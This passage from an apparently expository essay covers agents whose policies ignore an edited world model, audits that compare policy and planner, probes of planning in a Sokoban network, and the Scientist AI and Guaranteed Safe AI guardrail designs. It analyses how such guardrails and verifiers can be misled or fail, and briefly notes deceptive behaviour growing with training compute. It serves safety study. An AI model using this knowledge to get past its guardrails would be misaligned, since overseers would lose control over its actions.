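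When planning makes almost no difference, the policy may already agree with the model, or the planner may be unable to find an alternative. Suppose a hybrid draws 500 candidate routes from the robot's policy, the same number of samples as in the experiments. If the policy gives B a probability of 1.8%, about nine candidates use B, and the planner can find that B is now better. If years of success on A have reduced that probability to 0.01%, there is a 95% chance that no candidate uses B. The robot then takes A even though it plans on every trip and its model is correct. A proposal network that never proposes a fault fails in the same way.

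Overconfidence also slows retraining. In the simplest training method, each update changes the log-odds of A by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A. A policy that starts at 99.99% needs about 160 times as many updates to reach 50% as one that starts at 98.2%.

Tschantz and colleagues expect the balance between policy and planner to adjust when the environment changes, and mention preliminary experiments that support this. Anyone assessing a particular system would have to test this expectation with a policy as confident as the one that system uses.

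### Habits in animals

Psychologists have long tested animals for the same mismatch between what they know and what they do. The review *Place vs. Response Learning* credits the outcome-devaluation test to Adams and Dickinson, whose first experiments date from 1981. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, usually by pairing it with an injection that causes illness, and later return the rat to the lever. The behaviour is goal-directed if the rat now presses less, and a habit if it presses as much as before.

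The lever produces no food during the final test, so the rat cannot learn from experience that pressing has become pointless. To adjust, it has to combine its existing knowledge that the lever gives this food and that the food is now bad. The equivalent test for the robot is to edit the model, freeze the policy and see which route the robot takes.

The amount of training seems to matter, but the evidence is mixed. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a series of studies in which devaluation changed behaviour after moderate training but not after very long training. Similarly, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports that mice with limited training pressed less for a flavour after eating as much of it as they wanted for 45 minutes. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites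 many studies in which actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. An engineer should likewise be reluctant to infer from the length of training alone whether an agent uses its model.

As Tschantz and colleagues summarize it, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that two systems in the brain, one with a model and one without, compete to control behaviour, and that their relative uncertainty determines which one does. This would explain why practice favours habits, since experience makes the model-free habit system more certain.

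Software that copies this arrangement can choose wrongly if it measures uncertainty only by standard error. Suppose the value of a trip typically varies by 3, and the robot has stored a value of 10 for route A, based on 1,000 trips made before the road closed. That value has a standard error of about 0.1. The planner simulates 20 trips in the updated model and gets a value of about 1, with a standard error of 0.7. A simple arbiter that picks the estimate with the smaller standard error will follow the policy and take A.

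### When the planner is wrong too

Reinforcement-learning researchers have built a test for software agents on the same principle. The agent can reach two goals, with rewards of 4 and 2. After it has learned to prefer the first, the researchers reduce that goal's reward to 1 and train the agent only in an area around it that the agent cannot leave. The agent sees the new reward but gets no new experience elsewhere. The researchers then start it outside that area and check whether it heads for the second goal.

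*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to DreamerV2, which acts from a policy, and to PlaNet, which plans when it chooses each action. Both failed because their learned models were inaccurate, so planning with the model did not help. When the agents kept their old training data, their models continued to predict too high a reward for the first goal. Clearing that data let the models learn the new reward, but they forgot the rewards everywhere else.

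MuZero searches before every action, but *The LoCA Regret* (2020) found that it also fell well short of ideal, though it adapted better than a method without a model. Wan and colleagues suspect this is partly because the network that estimates values at the end of each search path is updated only for situations the agent visits. An agent that searches a few steps ahead and then relies on an outdated value estimate can still choose the wrong goal.

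In a simpler experiment, Wan and colleagues compared three agents that stored their models as tables. All three performed about equally well before the change, but only one adapted. The other two mostly moved back and forth without reaching either goal, so they earned less than an agent with no model, which kept going to the first goal and collected a reward of 1. An agent that adapts partially can therefore do worse than one that doesn't adapt at all, and its behavior can be harder to predict.

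In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) substantially improved adaptation in both PlaNet and DreamerV2 by deleting old records only if they came from situations similar to the newly observed ones. The standard versions failed again in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024).

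These results weaken the general claim that planners adapt immediately. They do not apply to the robot in the example, because its readable model stores the blockage as a single number that an engineer can change without altering the rest. With a learned model, an inspector should first check its predictions for the changed situation and for a few unchanged ones. If those predictions are right and the action is still wrong, the fault is in the policy or the search.

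### Measuring how often policy and planner disagree

The audit replaces the policy with a planner, like the earlier replacement tests on the factory's networks, but also edits the model:

1. Freeze the policy and collect situations in which the agent has to act.
2. In each situation, record the policy's action, the planner's action and the value of both according to the model.
3. Edit one reward or probability in the model by enough to change the planner's choice in many of the situations.
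4. Repeat step 2 with the edited model.

Suppose the robot's developers use 1,000 recorded trips, and route A is an option on 200 of them. At first, the policy and the planner disagree only on 40 of the other 800 trips, where the alternatives are almost equally good and the policy loses only 0.1 per trip. The developers then set the probability of a blockage on A to 90%. The planner changes its choice on all 200 trips where A is an option, but the policy doesn't change any of its choices.

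| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with disagreement | 4% | 24% |
| Average loss per trip | 0.004 | 1.004 |
| Policy follows the planner's change | – | 0 of 200 |

The first column measures how well the policy imitates the planner under the conditions it was trained for. The last row shows that the policy does not use the edited number. Disagreement rises by a factor of six but the loss rises by a factor of 250, so the audit should record both. If a policy samples its actions, comparing probabilities is better than comparing single draws.

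The planner is a useful reference only if it chooses good actions. Unguided search performed badly in MuZero's model, so developers should first test the planner on situations where they know the right action. The effect of an edit also depends on which part of the model it changes. In a Dreamer agent, changing a reward can't affect the frozen actor, but changing the part that converts images into states alters the actor's input, so the action may change without any planning.

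Developers can also run the planner alongside the policy during operation. If the planner checks a random 1% of trips and a fifth of trips involve route A, the first relevant check comes after 500 trips on average. By then the robot has taken the blocked route about 100 times and lost about 500. Developers can find the problem without those losses by editing the model before deployment. If the planner is fast enough to check every trip, the robot might as well use the planner's action and need the policy only to suggest candidates. Some designers would rather have no policy to audit, as with Scientist AI.

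### Plans inside a policy network

A policy network can learn to plan internally, so the difference between planners and policies is less clear than in the robot example. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has no separate world model, and its developers never programmed it to search.

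Bush and colleagues first looked for signs of a plan. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activity whether the player would later step onto each square, and from which direction. A second probe predicted whether a box would be pushed off each square, and in which direction. Each probe had only 160 parameters, and both did far better than probes given only the board. Together the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes abandoned a short route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the plans became more accurate.

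A probe can find information that a network does not use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans represented inside the network. They built levels with a short and a long solution, then altered the network's internal activity to represent the player never using the short one. They counted the change as a success if the player then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using untrained probes.

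| Layer changed | Longer walk | Untrained probe | Longer push | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for untrained probes varied by more than 30 percentage points in some cases, but the trained probes did better in every comparison. This is good evidence that the plans influence what the player does. The evidence comes mainly from one small game, although Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a second type of network. They consider it an open question whether agents in general learn to plan.

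Such a network can respond sensibly to changes it can see. Bush and colleagues show examples in which walls appear or disappear during a level and the network's internal plan changes accordingly. If the robot's policy worked like this, it might find its way around a barrier in front of its camera and still ignore a blockage that an engineer had entered in the world model, because it plans using what the network has learned about roads. Tests with visible obstacles therefore cannot replace the test in which an engineer edits the world model.

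Probes could give an inspector another way to predict the next action, by reading the agent's plan before it acts. The decoded Sokoban plans often had flaws, such as a missing step. The researchers also had to guess in advance which concepts the network might use, though squares and directions were an obvious guess on an eight-by-eight grid.

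## Two AI safety designs that pair an explicit world model with neural networks

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI agents. It would answer questions about the world without pursuing goals in it. One attraction of this design is that it has no policy that could ignore the world model. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

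The design has two parts, both neural networks. The world model generates theories about what causes what, written as statements in ordinary or formal language and meant to be readable. The inference machine performs amortized inference on these theories. It takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer.

### Averaging over theories

Suppose an agent that runs the factory proposes switching off a motor's cooling fan to save power. Under theory A, the motor's temperature depends only on its load, and the chance of damage is 1%. Under theory B, the temperature also depends on the fan, and the chance of damage is 31%.

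Scientist AI weights each theory by its posterior probability. A theory's prior halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, so if theory B is three bits longer than theory A, its prior is an eighth of A's. If the factory's records are four times as probable under B, A ends up twice as probable as B. If the chance of damage is 1% under A and 31% under B, the overall chance is 2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 31% = 11%. A guardrail with a limit of 5% therefore blocks the action, even though the more probable theory implies that it is safe. A network trained in the ordinary way might have learned only A and estimated the chance of damage at 1%.

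#### Generative flow networks

A real system cannot list every theory, so the world model has to generate theories with the right frequencies. Bengio and colleagues suggest building on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet learns to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward, which here is the prior times the likelihood. It should produce theory A two-thirds of the time and theory B one-third, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes reward, could produce A every time.

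It builds each object in steps. Here it first writes the statement about load, then either stops, which gives A, or adds the statement about the fan, which gives B. One common training loss, called trajectory balance, is:

loss = ( log [ Z · q(theory) / reward(theory) ] )²

The probability q(theory) is the product of the probabilities of the steps, and Z is one more number that training adjusts. (If the network can build the same theory in several ways, the formula needs another factor.)

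Let the rewards be 2 for A and 1 for B. If Z is 3 and the network stops after the first statement with probability 0.9, the loss is 0.09 for A and 1.45 for B. Both losses are zero when the network stops with probability 2/3. The importance weight, which is the reward divided by q, is then the same for every theory, so this loss trains the network to make its importance weights equal.

As with importance weights, the network can score perfectly on the theories it generates while missing others. If it always stops after the first statement and Z is 2, the loss for A is zero, but the network never generates B. Developers can reduce this risk by also training on theories from other sources, because they can compute the loss for any theory.

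### Learning to answer from simulated cases

The inference machine can learn from cases that the world model invents:

1. The world model generates a theory.
2. A program simulates a case from it, such as a shift with a certain load, the fan switched off and a damaged motor.
3. The program hides some of the values, and the inference machine estimates their probabilities from the rest.
4. Training adjusts the inference machine to give the hidden values a higher probability.

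Of 3,000 simulated cases with the fan off, about 2,000 come from theory A, and 20 of those end in damage. The other 1,000 come from theory B, and 310 of those end in damage. The best prediction from the fan setting alone is 330 / 3,000 = 11%. The inference machine can learn to average over theories without listing them at run time. The method resembles neural posterior estimation, except that the theory changes from case to case and the network must answer many kinds of questions.

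Bengio and colleagues argue that this should take much less real data than training a network directly on questions and answers, because describing how the world works is simpler than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. The equations of physics are short, but using them to predict a molecule's properties can take a huge amount of computation. Developers would need only enough real data to identify the theories, and could then simulate as many cases as their computing power allows, including dangerous ones that rarely occur in real data.

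Go is a favourable example because its rules are known. The paper concedes that model-based methods have generally been less successful when the world model has to be learned. If the learned theories are wrong, an inference machine trained on cases simulated from them will learn to reproduce the theories' errors.

The argument also implies that readable theories will not make the answers readable. If the rules fit on a page but good answers require a large network, someone who reads the page has seen very little of the computation. Bengio and colleagues accept this, writing that the intuitive answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable", as it does for most questions put to human experts.

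### One correct answer, in the limit

The training objective has a single best solution, which gives the correct posterior probability for each question. At that solution, the network's answers cannot depend on their effect on the world. An exception is a question that assumes something impossible, because the conditional probability is then 0/0 and any answer satisfies the objective. The designers want a guardrail to reject such questions. A question that assumes something nearly impossible has a correct answer, but training may hardly constrain the network's answer unless developers deliberately simulate such cases.

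A different problem arises when a prediction affects its own outcome, because more than one forecast can then be accurate. If publishing a forecast of a bank run makes customers withdraw their money, forecasts of 5% and 90% might each be accurate once published. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that Scientist AI chooses between such forecasts outside its prediction network. The network estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and separate code, called the scaffold, decides which forecast to release. People can read the scaffold's rule for choosing, but they can't predict which forecast will appear without knowing that rule.

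The designers also argue that more computing power brings the answers closer to the correct ones. The network can train on as many simulated cases as computation allows, whereas real examples eventually run short. They contrast this with language models, citing evidence that deceptive behaviour increases with training compute. However, training may not find the best solution even if there is only one, and their guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite computation.

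*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument formally but assumes the convergence instead of proving it. It assumes that the share of questions with more than a small error shrinks to zero as training continues. At any finite stage of training, some answers can still be badly wrong. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one in every 1,000 harmful plans. If an agent submits 1,000 harmful plans and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the guardrail approves at least one. The paper excludes adversarial questions from its guarantee.

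### Theories that training misses or misjudges

Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, since nobody can be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. If the world model never generates theory B, every simulated case comes from theory A and the inference machine learns to output 1%. The guardrail then lets the agent switch off the fan. Further training on the same theories only brings the output closer to 1%.

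Their partial remedy is to include all existing human theories as candidates, which covers only hazards that people already know about. Readability also helps, because an engineer who reads the generated theories may notice that none of them mentions the fan.

The inference machine can also change the probability the system assigns to each theory. A theory usually leaves many details unstated, so the probability it gives to the data is another intractable sum, which the inference machine may have to estimate. Suppose it underestimates the likelihood of the records under theory B by a factor of ten. B's posterior probability falls from 33% to 4.8%, and the estimated chance of damage falls from 11% to 2.4%, which is below the limit. The world model then generates fewer cases from B, so the inference machine gets less training on B and its estimate may become even worse.

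Bengio and colleagues describe this effect as useful because it favors faster approximations over theories that make inference slow, much as chemists use simpler theories where the equations of quantum physics would take too long to solve. They also expect it to count against theories that contain a hidden agent, since planning takes computation. But it would also count against a theory that describes a real hazard if that theory is hard to compute. An inspector can check for this by using a slower method to estimate the likelihood for a few theories, including some to which the system assigns low probability.

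### Whether an explanation produced the answer

The 2026 paper calls the inference machine the Predictor and describes two ways it can produce an answer. It can return a probability directly. Alternatively, a network called the Explainer proposes relevant statements, the Predictor estimates their probabilities, and the program averages over the possibilities.

For the fan, the Explainer might propose "the fan keeps the motor cool". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 1/3, and puts the chance of damage at 31% if it is true and 1% if it is false. The weighted average is again 11%. Because the explanation is part of the calculation, a reader can redo the arithmetic and see that the answer would rise to 31% if the statement were certain.

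If the Predictor returned 11% directly and a user asked why afterwards, the statements it gave as reasons might have played no part in producing the answer. Bengio and colleagues use the same symbol for both kinds of answer, so an inspector would have to check which kind the software returned.

A statement can enter the calculation without being a reason for the answer. Suppose the Explainer proposes "today is Tuesday". The Predictor puts the chance of damage at 11% whether or not this is true, so the average is also 11%. The two conditional probabilities are equal, so a reader can easily see that the statement is irrelevant. It is harder to know whether to believe the 31% in the better explanation, which came directly from the network. The user can ask for an explanation of that number too, but every chain of explanations ends in numbers that the network produced without explanation.

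Bengio and colleagues argue that training penalizes explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. Users can apply a similar test at run time by comparing the direct answer with the average. If the direct answer is 3% and the average is 11%, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct, because the same Predictor supplied all the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could encode beliefs that never appear in its statements, and that the problem of extracting a model's knowledge is "not fully resolved".

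### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

The 2026 paper also gives a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, defined as one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit even behind a guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of randomly initialized Predictors with similar training loss. C is a limit on how much training can multiply the share in each group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a billion. According to the paper, neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice.

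The case for a small C is that training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so nothing directly pushes it towards harm. The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

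The example is only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, R could be much larger. If all 10,000 errors had one common cause, such as a missing theory about how these conversations affect people, the share would be 1%. The bound is therefore least convincing for the kind of failure the designers expect from an incomplete search.

Small risks can also add up across outputs. If each of 100 released answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects added, the odds would rise by a factor of about 150. Bengio and colleagues note that safety over a series of outputs needs a separate check or assumption.

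Researchers have built parts of this design on a small scale. They have used GFlowNets to generate causal models from an approximate posterior, but according to the 2025 paper, this work covers only short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems. The 2026 paper requires a step that converts text into statements and separates "X is true" from "someone claimed X", but does not provide a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the paper as a mathematical framework. The case for the complete design rests on arguments, because the measurements cited in the 2025 paper concern much smaller systems.

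### Checking an action against the model

*AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI as complementary to independent verification and operational controls. Guaranteed Safe AI makes verification the centre of the design. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a system with three components:

- a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings;
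- a specification that defines which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier that provides a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

Bengio is a co-author, and ARIA, a British research funding agency, has supported work on the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. The network that proposes actions can remain opaque because approval does not depend on how it found them.

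Suppose a network plans when to switch off the factory's fan. According to the world model, the motor warms by 3 to 5 °C per hour when the fan is off. The motor is now at 45 °C, and the specification requires it to stay at or below 60 °C. The network proposes three hours without the fan. The verifier assumes the fastest warming, 5 °C per hour, calculates hourly temperatures of 50, 55 and 60 °C, and approves the plan. It would reject a fourth hour because the motor could reach 65 °C, although it might reach only 57 °C.

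If the model is right, anyone who knows it and the specification can predict that approved plans will keep the motor at or below 60 °C. They still cannot predict which plan the network will propose, so the system is not fully transparent even though its guarantee about the result is readable.

Importance weighting also uses a model to limit the influence of an opaque network, but it fails in a different way.

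| | Weighting | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| What the network proposes | Hidden states | An action or plan |
| What the model is used for | Computing a weight for each draw | Proving that the plan meets the specification |
| If the network misses something | The answer can be wrong without warning | The system may overlook a better plan |
| If the computation is too hard | The estimate is unreliable | The system cannot approve the plan |

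A network that never proposes a fault can make the weighted probability of a fault zero. If a planning network never proposes the best fan schedule, the factory wastes some electricity, but the verifier still approves only plans that meet the specification. A valid proof must also cover every case the world model allows, however improbable.

Some specifications bring back the difficulty of exact inference. To show that the probability of damage is below 5%, the verifier needs an upper bound on a sum that may be intractable, though it does not need the exact value. If the true probability is 1%, a proven bound of 4% is enough, but a bound of 8% would block a safe action. The inspector's earlier figure of 16.8% for the probability of a factory fault was also an upper bound.

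### Objections to verification

A proof can contain no mistakes and still approve an unsafe plan if its world model is wrong. If the motor can actually warm by 6 °C per hour, the approved plan could take it to 63 °C. A faulty sensor that reads 45 °C when the motor is at 50 °C would cause the same kind of failure. Supporters can reply that the model only needs to give safe limits, not exact predictions. Allowing for warming of up to 7 °C per hour would protect the motor in the first case, but would reduce the approved time without the fan to two hours. The system can also monitor the temperature and switch the fan back on if the motor warms faster than the model allows. These measures work well for a motor, but for an AI that advises governments or writes software for millions of people, limits wide enough to be safe might rule out almost every useful action.

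The specification can be even harder to write. "At or below 60 °C" is clear, but Bengio and colleagues say it appears impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. The 2026 paper adds that a definition of harm able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. One option is to use verification only where people can state measurable limits. Another, proposed in Scientist AI, is to consider several interpretations of a rule and reject an action if any plausible one implies too much risk. The second option handles vague rules better but replaces the proof with a neural network's estimate.

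The network can supply a proof along with its plan, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. This helps answer another possible objection, that proofs about complex plans would take too long to find. A faulty proof fails the check, so the network that writes it can be opaque too. If no proof arrives in time, the system can fall back on a safe default, such as leaving the fan on, or on a simpler AI with narrower limits. This requires a default that is safe in the situation, and stopping, for example, is not safe for an aircraft in flight.

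The two designs could also work together. Scientist AI could supply the theories, and a verifier could require an action to be safe under every theory with a posterior probability above 1%. Switching off the fan would fail this test because the chance of damage under theory B is 31%. It would fail even if the inference machine had wrongly reduced B's probability to 4.8%, an error that got the action past the averaging guardrail. But if the world model had never generated theory B, both checks would approve the action.
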